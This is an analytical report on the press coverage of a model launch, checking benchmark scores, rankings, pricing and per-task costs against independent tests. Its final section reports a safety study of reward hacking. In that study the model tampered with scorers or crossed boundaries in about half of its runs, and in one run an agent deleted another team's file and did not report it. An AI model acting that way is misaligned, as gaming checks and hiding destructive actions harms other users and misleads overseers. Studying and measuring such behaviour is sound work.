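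Mitchell erred slightly in the other direction. He concluded that Grok had beaten its predecessor throughout but "in several categories it still trailed a rival". It trailed in five of the seven, which readers could work out because he had printed every score.

He explained the test settings less well than the scores. He wrote "Fable 5.1 Max" throughout, as if "Max" were part of the model's name rather than its effort setting. He gave no setting for Sol, which also ran at max, and mentioned Grok's only for DeepSWE. A reader might have concluded that SpaceXAI had picked a stronger edition of Anthropic's model and an ordinary one of OpenAI's.

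Mitchell's finding about the predecessor is the safest conclusion to draw from the table, and it shows how easily readers can mistake a model's improvement for a high rank among its competitors. Franzen singled out Terminal-Bench as an area of particular improvement. Grok's score there had nearly doubled but was still well below Fable 5.1's, so a headline about "coding gains" would be accurate but wouldn't mean that Grok had caught up.

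### The $4.69 task

Deutscher reported a cost per task as well as token prices. She wrote that Grok 4.7 "completed the challenges" in CursorBench for an average of $4.69 each, which put it ahead of Sol and Fable 5.1. Cost per task is closer than token price to what a customer pays, but two words in her account could mislead.

One problem is the word "completed". Grok scored 46.3% on the benchmark, so it did not succeed at every task, and $4.69 was the average cost per task whether or not it succeeded. If the score is simply the share of tasks solved, each solved task cost about $10. The same calculation would also raise the figures for Sol and Fable 5.1, and it would raise Sol's by a larger percentage than Grok's because Sol scored lower.

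The other is "ahead", which here refers to cost. Fable 5.1 had the higher score, but Deutscher's article contains no CursorBench scores, so a hurried reader could easily have thought that Grok had won outright.

She did add that SpaceX had tested versions of the rival models that put quality before economy, by which she meant the max effort setting. The $4.69 figure therefore supports a comparison with those two models only at their most expensive setting.

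Deutscher also told readers that SpaceX had recently acquired Cursor, which developed the benchmark, so they could judge the result knowing that SpaceX owned the test. Mitchell listed CursorBench first among his results and named Cursor as a place to use the model, but did not mention who owned the company.

Both writers missed a similar connection in the safety results. SpaceXAI reported that Grok let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, a cybersecurity test that its announcement called "our benchmark". Mitchell repeated the figure and Deutscher reported that Grok had set a record, but neither told readers that SpaceXAI had made the test. Both presented the result alongside one from a biosafety test by another company, LatchBio.

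Deutscher's most useful observation about Grok's standing was that GPT-6 Astra, which is missing from SpaceXAI's table, had scored higher on EEBench, the electrical engineering test. Mitchell reported that Grok's 64.0% was ahead of Sol and Fable 5.1, as it was in the table, and BriefTea included the same score in its short summary. Neither mentioned Astra's higher score.

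## Articles that ranked Grok 4.7 against its rivals

Few writers ranked Grok 4.7 explicitly. On launch day, Decrypt's Jose Antonio Lanz called the model bigger but late to the frontier, and the summary of his article put it "still in second place". Musk ranked SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, after Anthropic and OpenAI, but argued that speed and cost made Grok a good everyday choice. *Cheap Intelligence*, Pillai's 27 September technology column for India's Open Magazine, gave no numerical rank but placed Grok close to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and clearly below Fable and Astra.

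None of these articles ranked Grok 4.7 first. It came second or third, depending mostly on whether one counts models or companies and on the kind of work.

### Second, third or fourth

Grok 4.6's rank had already depended on how ties were counted and whether models or companies were compared. In August Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, level with Sol and just behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. The technology investor Gene Munster described this as a jump from eighth place to fourth, according to the share-trading platform Webull. VentureBeat called the same model the world's third best in a report that Franzen linked to in September. Both descriptions fit a tie for third. Among companies, SpaceXAI was joint second, because Anthropic made both of the higher-scoring models.

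Grok ranked even higher on a narrower test, Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, which covers tool use and tasks with many steps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that the two models shared first place with a score of 59, ahead of Fable 5 and Sol. An article in August could therefore have accurately ranked Grok anywhere from first to fourth.

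The same thing happens with Grok 4.7. The table below combines the scores SpaceXAI published with those OpenAI published for Astra and Opus 5. It covers the four tests on which both Grok and Astra have a score, apart from electrical engineering, where Astra also beat Grok.

| Test | Models, best first | Grok 4.7 among these models | SpaceXAI among the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Astra and Fable 5.1 (tied), Opus 5, Grok 4.7, Sol | 4th of 5 | 3rd |
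| DeepSWE v1.1 | Astra, Opus 5, Sol, Grok 4.7, Fable 5.1 | 4th of 5 | 3rd |
| HealthBench Professional | Astra, Fable 5.1, Sol, Grok 4.7, Opus 5 | 4th of 5 | 3rd |
| GDPval | Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7, Astra | 2nd of 3 | 2nd |

Musk's third place matches both coding tests. The gap on Terminal-Bench is almost 20 points, but on DeepSWE only 3.1 points separate Astra in first place from Grok in fourth, and a rerun could easily change the order. "Second place" fits GDPval, the set of professional tasks, and the August count of companies, but it would be too generous for coding.

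Musk's ranking of his own company third is more believable than a first-place ranking would have been. He had already conceded Anthropic's lead in July. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported him saying that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's strongest, and that a successor to Mythos would surely be ready soon. He had some business reason to speak well of Anthropic, which was leasing computing capacity from his company, but it is hard to see what he would gain by placing OpenAI ahead as well.

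Speed is the weaker part of Musk's case for everyday use. The standard Grok 4.7 is probably slightly slower than Fable 5.1 and Astra, and the fast version costs twice as much. The claim that the model suits everyday tasks is stronger. SpaceXAI trained it to work inside Grok Bot, its assistant, and said that this made it better at conversation and general office work. But none of the seven benchmarks in the company's table measures conversation, so the scores neither support nor undermine that claim.

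Pillai attributed his ranking to "benchmark reports" without naming any. The ranking works well as an average, but less well for particular kinds of work. Placing Grok "within touching distance" of Sol understates its results on SpaceXAI's seven tests, since it beat Sol on five of them. The same description overstates how close Grok came to Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, where it was almost 15 points behind. Placing Grok "clearly below" Fable and Astra is right for long command-line jobs, but wrong for legal work, where Grok outscored Fable 5.1, and for GDPval, where it outscored Astra.

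Ranking only three companies also leaves out Meta. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above both Astra and Sol, on the same version of the index that had put Grok 4.6 level with Sol. That placed SpaceXAI behind Anthropic and Meta, and level with OpenAI. The revised index then moved Astra up to share first place. Still, anyone calling SpaceXAI second or third among all AI companies that month needed a reason to place Meta lower, and Pillai did not mention Meta's models.

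### What "late" can mean

*Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Releases Grok 4.7 Ahead of New OpenAI, Anthropic Models* (Adeyemi, 2026), published by the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, presented the launch as early relative to releases still to come. Decrypt called Grok 4.7 late the same day, which makes sense if one compares it with the releases already out.

Calling a model "late" can mean that it came out after its rivals, that it only equals models its rivals have already replaced, or that customers have made their choice and will not come back. The first two claims can be checked against release dates, which clearly show that Grok 4.7 came out after its rivals.

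| Rival model | Release in 2026 | Days before Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (limited preview) | 26 June | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (limited release) | 3 September | 18 |

The 18-day gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is counted from Astra's limited release, so it was shorter for developers who had to wait for access. Even they probably got Astra first. CometAPI, a company that sells access to other firms' models, advertised Astra as live on a page where it still told developers to treat Grok 4.7 as an upcoming model. That is weak evidence on its own, because CometAPI could have added a new banner to an old page. Artificial Analysis had also tested Astra by 9 September, twelve days before Grok 4.7 appeared.

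Musk's missed deadline explains little of this. The Standard reported that he had promised the model for around 12 September. Even if it had arrived then, it would have come 50 days after Opus 5 and nine days after Astra.

The two lags also measure different things, and the shorter one is worse for SpaceXAI. If Musk was right that Grok 4.7 roughly equalled Opus 5, SpaceXAI took 59 days to match it. Grok 4.7 had not matched Astra at coding by launch day, so that lag had reached 18 days and was still growing. On GDPval, Grok had already passed Astra, so there was no lag.

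The 59 days between Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 may understate how far Grok was behind, because Opus 5 mainly offered something close to Fable 5's ability at a lower price. Musk was already describing Fable as released when Zimmermann wrote on 9 July, 74 days before Grok 4.7. A customer willing to pay Anthropic's top price could therefore have had roughly the same ability at least two weeks before Opus 5 went on sale.

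Grok 4.6 had already nearly matched Opus 5 in August, yet in September Musk forecast only rough parity for Grok 4.7, "better in some ways, worse in others" in the post that Pillai quoted. By SpaceXAI's own scores, Grok 4.7 beat its predecessor on all seven tests, which contradicts the idea that the larger model had gained almost nothing. A more likely explanation for the forecast is that August's easier tests had made Grok 4.6 look closer to Opus 5 than it was.

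The charge that rivals had already replaced the models Grok 4.7 equalled was wrong on launch day, 21 September. Opus 5 was still Anthropic's newest Opus model, and OpenAI still sold Sol as its cheaper alternative to Astra. By 24 September Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol, so the charge could at most have been right by then.

Adeyemi's headline was therefore accurate, but Grok 4.7's lead over those models mattered very little, because its closest competitors had changed before a buyer could finish a week-long evaluation.

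Peers had made a looser version of the complaint in July, when he called SpaceX "late to the party" with both Grok 4.5 and a tool for building voice agents, because firms such as Sierra already sold voice agents widely and a model for agentic coding was hardly novel. He meant that SpaceX had entered existing markets, where a company can still succeed with a good enough product. In the same article, he took the releases as a sign that SpaceXAI had more to offer than rented computing capacity.

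### Pillai's argument from price

Pillai accepted that Grok lagged but argued that it was still a serious competitor. Grok's output tokens cost much less than those of the leading models, and in his view most users do not need the best technology. He added that Chinese models were cheaper still, but people in many markets outside China distrusted them over privacy and security.

He gave an example of this distrust in the same column. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had admitted that its coding tool, ZCode, was sending users' code to overseas servers without their consent. The company blamed an indexing feature that was on by default and said it had fixed the problem. Chinese users discovered it, so they share the worry with foreigners. However, the problem was in the coding tool, and developers can use a model without its maker's tool.

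The price list that Franzen published on launch day shows how much competition Grok had among low-priced models. The last column uses those prices to calculate the cost of a job with one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, with no discount for cached text.

| Model | Developer's country | Input / output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.44 |
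| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | US | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | US | $1.25 / $4.25 | $2.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (peak hours) | China | $1.32 / $3.96 | $2.11 |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | China | $1.40 / $4.40 | $2.28 |
| Grok 4.7 (prompts up to 200,000 tokens) | US | $2 / $6 | $3.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | China | $2 / $6 | $3.20 |
| Grok 4.7 (longer prompts) | US | $4 / $12 | $6.40 |

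Pillai was broadly right about Chinese prices. Eight Chinese models on Franzen's list cost less than Grok. But Qwen3.8-Max cost the same, and the cheapest entry was American, a "Contributor" version of Muse Spark at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output.

The American models are a bigger problem for Pillai's argument. Distrust of Chinese developers helps Grok only if it is the only cheap model left, and it isn't. Muse Spark 1.3 is the strongest counterexample, since it cost about a third less than Grok on this job and had scored higher than Grok 4.6's 61 on Artificial Analysis' old index. Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6, so it may have been worth the extra money, but readers of his column would not have known they had a choice. Luna is a weaker model and a less direct competitor. Google's price was temporary and due to double on 1 January 2027, when the same job would cost $3, still slightly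 less than with Grok.

Other prices at this end of the market had also changed, while Grok's had stayed the same. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) listed Luna and Grok 4.5 at the same output price on 17 July, $6 per million tokens. By September, Luna cost $1.20, a fifth of Grok's price.

Grok's doubled rate for long prompts matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. SpaceXAI had trained the model for jobs that take hours, during which an agent can build up a very long prompt from files and its own earlier steps. Once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens, Grok's input price equals Sol's standard input price, and its output price rises from 30% to 60% of Sol's. Most of the people Pillai had in mind probably keep their requests short and would never pay the doubled rate.

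### Whether buyers would wait for Grok

PitchBook's analysts rejected the idea that buyers want cheap tokens. They argued that the token price is almost useless for estimating the cost of a task, which depends far more on an agent's repeated steps and failures. They were writing about Grok 4.5 and its rivals, two months before Grok 4.7, but their objection applies directly to Pillai's case.

Which side is right depends on how much it costs to find and repair a model's failures. The job above costs $3.20 with Grok and $20 with Fable 5.1. For a rough estimate, suppose both models use the same number of tokens and their benchmark scores are their chances of success. On work like Terminal-Bench, Grok would fail 62% of the time and Fable about 42%. If someone has to repair every failure, Fable becomes cheaper once a repair costs more than about $84. On work like CursorBench, where the two models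 are closer, that threshold is about $305.

An hour or two of a programmer's time could easily cost $84. When a user asks for an email draft, they see a bad answer at once and ask again, so fixing it costs almost nothing and Grok is easily the better choice. Pillai's claim that most users do not need the best model is therefore plausible for ordinary requests but doubtful for the long professional jobs that SpaceXAI was advertising. He gave no figures on what users need. PitchBook's view that reliability justifies a higher price also depends on how often the cheaper model fails.

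The most negative verdict on SpaceXAI came on 31 August, three weeks before the launch, when McIntyre (2026) suggested in *Musk Loses The AI Race* that Musk's AI ambitions might be dragging down both the rocket business and Starlink. The same outlet, 24/7 Wall St., had reported Grok's tie for first place eleven days earlier. The two articles are compatible, because a company can make a good model and still lose money on it, and McIntyre was writing for people deciding whether to own the shares. His headline is not evidence about Grok 4.7, which was not yet on sale.

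Axios had been more favorable in August, writing that Musk and Zuckerberg had defied "early obituaries" after a long spell in AI's second tier. Munster was even more optimistic, saying Musk had "put OpenAI and Anthropic on notice." He expected Grok to lead the Artificial Analysis ranking by January, helped by versions 4.7 and 5.0. According to Webull, this was partly because Grok 4.7 would be the first version to use data from Cursor. But Cursor had already worked on Grok 4.5, so its contribution was probably less new than he thought.

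Release dates cannot show whether Grok 4.7 came too late to win customers. It may not have, because developers could use it through routers and cloud platforms that also offer its rivals, where trying a new model can take little more than a change of settings. Developers could still switch to Grok after the summer, but they could leave just as easily, and within three days of its launch they could try Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol instead.

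## What independent tests found on capability and cost

Artificial Analysis had results for Grok 4.7 within about a day of its release, and the results weakened the case for it as a cheap substitute for the leading models. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), a blog article of 30 September, reports that the model cost $3.74 per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting. Grok 4.6 had cost $1.86 at its default setting, although both models had the same token prices.

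The blog took both numbers from Artificial Analysis. The firm's comparison page, *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, also lists $1.86 for the older model. That is some reason to trust the blog's figure for the newer one.

### How the index works

Artificial Analysis released version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

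| Group | Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates steps in business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source programs | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works from a command line | 66 | 10% |
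| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research procedures | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts, or admits ignorance | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The firm tests each model itself, running some of the smaller sets of tasks three to five times, and measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Marking differs between benchmarks. On FrontierCode, for example, an attempt that fails any essential check gets zero. The cost per task is a weighted average of what the firm's runs would cost at the developer's prices, including failed attempts. Nearly all the tasks are in English and text, so the index cannot show whether SpaceXAI had fixed Grok 4.7's handling of images, which Musk had said still needed work.

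The September tests of Grok 4.7 used version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, which had ten benchmarks. For version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three of those and added two, and 60% of the index now relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see. One of the three it removed was GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which SpaceXAI's chart showed Grok 4.7 well ahead of Astra. The revision may therefore have weakened Grok's position somewhat against OpenAI.

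The firm had tried to avoid changing the test so often. In announcing September's first revision, Artificial Analysis said it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through the summer's big releases, until models began improving too quickly. The figures for Grok 4.6 show what the revisions did to a model that stayed the same:

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Effort | Grok 4.6's score | Cost per task |
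|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | Before 4.2 | high | 61 | $0.84 |
| September | 4.3 series | high | 44 | $1.86 |
| September | 4.3 series | xhigh | 44 | $2.32 |
| 1 December | 5.0.2 | xhigh | 31 | $4.68 |

The August and December rows differ in both effort setting and version. The effort setting explains little of the difference, since in September xhigh added only 25% to the cost and nothing to the score. Costs per task, like scores, are therefore comparable only within one version.

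### Where Grok 4.7 ranked

Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, reported several of Artificial Analysis' measurements the day after the launch, but not the overall score. In September, Grok 4.6 had an overall score of 44, Sol had about 47, and Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead at 53. Setting aside minor revisions that month, Grok 4.7 had to score about three points higher than Grok 4.6 to match Sol and nine points higher to match the leaders.

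Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 in October with 58 points, followed by Astra with 57 and the new GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Grok 4.7 could therefore have scored at most 50, at least seven points below Astra. SpaceXAI would then be joint third among the companies at best, consistent with the third place Musk had given it in agentic coding.

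The evidence on coding is more limited. Grok led none of the nine benchmarks in version 5, including the two on coding. Opus 5.5 came first on FrontierCode with 46%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench with 67%. Both models came out after Grok 4.7, so these results do not establish how it ranked in September.

Artificial Analysis' measurements give some support to SpaceXAI's coding scores. The firm measured Grok 4.6 at 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where SpaceXAI had published 20.3%, and at 1,534 on AA-Briefcase, where SpaceXAI had published 1,546. SpaceXAI evidently did not understate Grok 4.6's results to make the new model look better, which makes the new model's near-doubling to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench more believable.

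The clearest independent finding on Grok 4.7's ability is that it did no better than Grok 4.6 on a test of factual knowledge. Cross reported that it answered 47% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, compared with 48% for Grok 4.6. This is surprising because Decrypt introduced the model as "bigger", and larger base models usually retain more facts. SpaceXAI's gains seem to have come in how the model works through long tasks, which were the focus of the extra training.

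Grok 4.7 was more likely than Grok 4.6 to decline a question when it did not have the right answer. Its hallucination rate was 29%, down from 34%. The rate covers only the questions that a model does not get right, and measures how often it answers them wrongly instead of declining. Those questions made up 53% of the test for Grok 4.7, so it gave wrong answers to about 15% of all questions, compared with 18% for Grok 4.6. Cross overstated the problem by taking the rate to mean that the model makes things up nearly one time in three. The test also gave the model no search tool, which it would normally have on a long job.

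### Why the same token price produced a larger bill

Digital Matters' comparison of $3.74 with $1.86 overstates the cost increase because it sets Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort against Grok 4.6 at high effort. The blog also compared the two models at equal settings. The cost rose 47% at high effort, which puts Grok 4.7 at about $2.73, and 61% at xhigh.

| Model | Cost per task at a lower effort | Cost per task at the highest effort |
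|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $1.86 (high) | $2.32 (xhigh) |
| Grok 4.7 | about $2.73 (high) | $3.74 (xhigh) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.82 (low) | $3.26 (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $2.37 (low) | about $8.15 (max) |

Fable 5.1's cost of $8.15 is an estimate based on Astra's cost of $3.26. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

At their highest settings, Grok 4.7 cost about 15% more per task than Astra, even though Astra's input tokens cost five times as much and its output tokens eight times as much. One of September's index revisions could have caused a difference that small. But even if the two models cost the same per task, Grok's lower token prices would have given it no cost advantage over a model that very probably scored higher.

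Both Digital Matters and Cross blamed Grok 4.7's cost on how much it writes. At xhigh it produced about 81,000 output tokens per task, compared with 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at high and 27,000 for Astra at max. But these tokens cannot explain most of the cost. At $6 per million, 81,000 tokens cost $0.49, or 13% of the $3.74 per task. The extra 45,000 tokens account for only $0.27 of the $1.88 difference in cost per task between the two Grok models.

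Most of the cost must have come from input tokens. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so a longer job means both more steps and more to reread at each one. In its tests on version 5, Artificial Analysis recorded 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens for Grok 4.6, or about 57 input tokens for each output token.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 4,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 1,500. New text costs $2 per million tokens to read, and cached text $0.50.

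| | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | 96,000 tokens, $0.19 | 176,000 tokens, $0.35 |
| Old text reread | 1,064,000 tokens, $0.53 | 3,744,000 tokens, $1.87 |
| Text written | 30,000 tokens, $0.18 | 60,000 tokens, $0.36 |
| Total | $0.90 | $2.58 |

Doubling the number of steps nearly triples the bill, even if prices stay the same. After 46 steps, the record in this example would pass 200,000 tokens, at which point every rate would double. Developers can delay that by having the model summarise its earlier work, but the summary may omit a detail the model needs later.

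SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 for longer work and more careful checking, which could easily have raised both its scores and its cost. The totals don't show whether the model took more steps or longer ones.

Grok 4.7's longer output also takes more time to generate. Grok 4.6 ran at roughly 55 tokens a second in September, and SpaceXAI said the new model would keep that speed. At that rate, Grok 4.7 would take about 25 minutes to write 81,000 tokens, while Astra would write its 27,000 in about seven. The fast version of Grok would still need 12 minutes, so the slogan "twice as fast" does not hold against Astra on this measure.

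Digital Matters reported that SpaceXAI offered the fast version only through Cursor and its own coding tool, Grok Build, so the default that Mitchell described could not have applied to developers who used the public API. Programmers who left the fast version on in those two tools would have paid about $7.50 per task at xhigh for the same token use, close to the estimate for Fable 5.1.

### When a failure costs more than the tokens

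All these figures leave out the cost of getting a task wrong. In July, PitchBook, an investment data firm, added $17 for every failed attempt to the cost of the tokens, then calculated the cost of each task that a model eventually completed. The analysis covers Grok 4.5, and PitchBook wrote it to explain to investors why Anthropic could charge more than its rivals.

If a model succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and (1 − *p*)/*p* of them fail. With an attempt costing *c*, the expected cost of a completed task is:

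(*c* + $17 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

PitchBook assumed that every model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000 per attempt. On that assumption, an attempt costs $0.19 with Grok 4.5 and $0.60 with Claude Opus 4.8. The table applies PitchBook's formula to both models.

| Success rate | Grok 4.5, tokens only | Grok 4.5, with failures | Opus 4.8, tokens only | Opus 4.8, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
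| 90% | $0.21 | $2.10 | $0.67 | $2.56 |
| 75% | $0.26 | $5.92 | $0.80 | $6.47 |
| 65% | $0.30 | $9.45 | $0.92 | $10.08 |

Grok's token bill is two-thirds smaller than Opus's, so Grok is always cheaper when the two succeed equally often. But if Opus succeeds 90% of the time, Grok has to succeed about 88% of the time to cost no more.

PitchBook's arithmetic is sound, but its conclusion depends on numbers it chose. The success rates are hypothetical. The assumption of equal token use is unrealistic, as the gap between Grok 4.7 and Astra shows, and the attempts are small for agentic work. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Grok 4.5 at $0.31 per task on its general index and $2.59 on its coding-agent index, the latter almost 14 times PitchBook's figure. When attempts cost more, the fixed $17 has less influence on the result.

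With September's measured costs, the failure argument gives different results for each of Grok 4.7's rivals. Suppose each model gets one attempt and a person repairs any failure for $17. Fable 5.1 at max costs about $4.40 more per attempt than Grok at xhigh, so it is the better buy only if it succeeds at least 26 percentage points more often. Even its large lead on Terminal-Bench was only 20 points. Astra was slightly cheaper than Grok at these settings, so it doesn't need a higher success rate. Against Grok at its default effort, Astra would need a lead of about three points.

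A failure often costs much less than $17. When a programmer already has automatic tests, software can reject a bad attempt and start another without anyone reading it, so the only cost is tokens. In PitchBook's own table, Grok 4.5 with a 65% success rate costs $0.30 per completed task, less than half as much as Opus 4.8 at 90%, even though Grok fails more than three times as often.

Even with automatic checking, Grok 4.7 would not have beaten Astra on cost for long command-line jobs. If a Terminal-Bench task costs about as much as the average index task, each success would cost $9.80 with Grok, $5.60 with Astra and $14.10 with Fable 5.1. These figures use the companies' published success rates and assume that a model is as likely to succeed on a retry as on its first attempt, which is often untrue. A model that scores 38% may solve the same 38% of tasks every time, so retrying the rest would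 waste money with any model. Automatic tests also miss some problems, which is why FrontierCode measures whether a program's maintainer would accept a change as well as whether it runs.

Cross made a similar calculation for legal work. From Grok 4.7's 19.6% on the Harvey benchmark, he concluded that a team should plan for about five attempts per success. At $3.74 each, those would cost about $19. But he did not make the same calculation for its rivals. On SpaceXAI's figures, Fable 5.1 would need 15 attempts and Sol 40, so the result Cross presented as a weakness was one of Grok's best. Legal work is also a poor fit for retries, because a lawyer has to read each draft to find out whether it failed.

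### Which press claims the tests support

Franzen's was the most accurate launch-day report on price. He warned that high token use could cancel out Grok's low prices, and it did in the comparison with Astra. But Grok still cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5.1 at the top settings.

Of these rivals, Fable 5.1 is also the only one that supports the claim of "half the operating cost of rival systems" in the summary of Daws's report. Sol is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis had found Astra about 15% more expensive than Sol per coding task. If the same ratio applied across the index, Sol would have cost about $2.80, roughly the same as Grok 4.7 at its default setting and a quarter less than Grok at xhigh. SpaceXAI's chart, which Deutscher cited, showed Grok as cheaper than Sol on CursorBench, so which model is cheaper probably depends on the kind of work.

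Measured costs also support Pillai's case for Grok most strongly on short requests. A one-step question involves no rereading, so it costs close to what the token prices suggest. Cost also depends on the effort setting. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* put Grok 4.6 at $0.25 per task on low effort, less than a third of its cost on high.

On coding, the tests are consistent with the headlines about gains but do not support any suggestion that Grok 4.7 led the field. The tests also indicate that the price claims held only for a time. By 27 October OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on version 5 of the index for $1.27 per task. On the same version, with minor updates, Grok 4.6 scored 31 for $4.68. Grok 4.7 could have scored up to 19 points more than Grok 4.6, but it would have had to cost about a quarter as much as Grok 4.6 to match OpenAI's price.

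## How the judgements held up in use and later tests

By early December 2026, Grok 4.7 had been on sale for almost eleven weeks. There was still little evidence on how many people used it, but more on how it behaved and what its competitors had done since its release. The most damaging result came on 1 December, when the safety-testing company Gray Swan reported that the model had cheated in about half of its test runs.

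### On offer and in use

Grok 4.7 was easy to get from the first day. Programmers could use it through Cursor, Grok Build, SpaceXAI's API and Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. On 21 September GitHub (2026) announced that the model would reach five Copilot plans and eight products, including Visual Studio Code, Xcode and Eclipse. The rollout was gradual, and in companies an administrator controlled access, so some programmers had to wait.

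Copilot's menu also offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so being listed there doesn't show that people used Grok 4.7. The most specific figure on uptake comes from online shopping, which SpaceXAI had not advertised the model for. Voss (2026) reports in *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders* that Grok agents handled 20% of the AI-driven orders that the fraud-prevention firm Forter tracked during the Black Friday sales. Despite the headline, Forter's figure is for Grok agents in general, not Grok 4.7 specifically. It probably doesn't cover the whole sales week either, since Voss published on the morning of Cyber Monday, US time.

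Grok's share had been about 21% in late October, so it barely changed. Meta's Muse agent had roughly 49% that month. The shopping figures mildly support Musk's view that Grok suits everyday tasks. They don't test Pillai's broader claim that most users don't need the best model, and they don't cover coding.

Later usage figures will be harder to interpret. Voss reported that on 12 October the company combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X's premium service in one subscription with a shared allowance, priced from free to $200 a month. People who pay for X may now try Grok's coding tools because they come with the subscription, and Cursor's customers get Grok even if they didn't want it.

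### What early users could tell

Launch-day posts by developers are weak evidence of how well the model works. Nobody could finish more than a few jobs that take many hours on the first day, and a single success could come from a model that succeeds 40% of the time or one that succeeds 90% of the time. To tell the two apart, a developer would need many attempts, preferably with a rival model tried on the same jobs.

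Companies that offer many models have more evidence to judge from, but their comments can also mislead. In August GitHub said Grok 4.6 had done well on terminal-based coding in its internal tests, especially on longer tasks. A month later the same model solved only about a fifth of the tasks on the harder version of Terminal-Bench. When GitHub introduced Grok 4.7, it reported no such findings and described only the work the model was meant for. GitHub may simply have had too little time before the same-day launch.

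In the one account SpaceXAI has published that names a task, relayed by Voss, the company said five Grok Bots had cut invoicing time from roughly 24 hours to minutes. SpaceXAI was describing its own product, and Grok 4.7 may account for little of the time saved, since Grok Bot came out in August.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. Averaged over 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, the second-highest rate among 20 models.

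In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Faisal did not name the model.

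| Model | Date in 2026 | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | By 21 September | 62.8% |

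The dates for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 are the dates of Gray Swan's reports, and the dates for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are the dates they became available in Copilot.

Comparing Grok 4.7 with GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 is a little unfair, because both are about two months newer and developers can reduce cheating quickly, as Anthropic did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The Opus models are fairer comparisons, because Opus 5.5 reached Copilot only a day after Grok 4.7 and Opus 5 is two months older than Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5, although Musk had called the two roughly equal in capability.

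With only 25 scenarios, the scores are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Grok's could be as wide as 20 points either way, from 31% to 71%, if it cheated every time in some scenarios and never in others. Grok may therefore be no worse than the weakest open-weight model, but the uncertainty is too small to explain its gap with Opus 5.

The rates are shares of runs, and the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Faisal mistakenly described them as shares of scenarios, which would suggest that Grok cheated in about 13 of the 25. The score also does not mean that Grok will cheat on half of a customer's jobs, since many jobs offer no useful shortcut.

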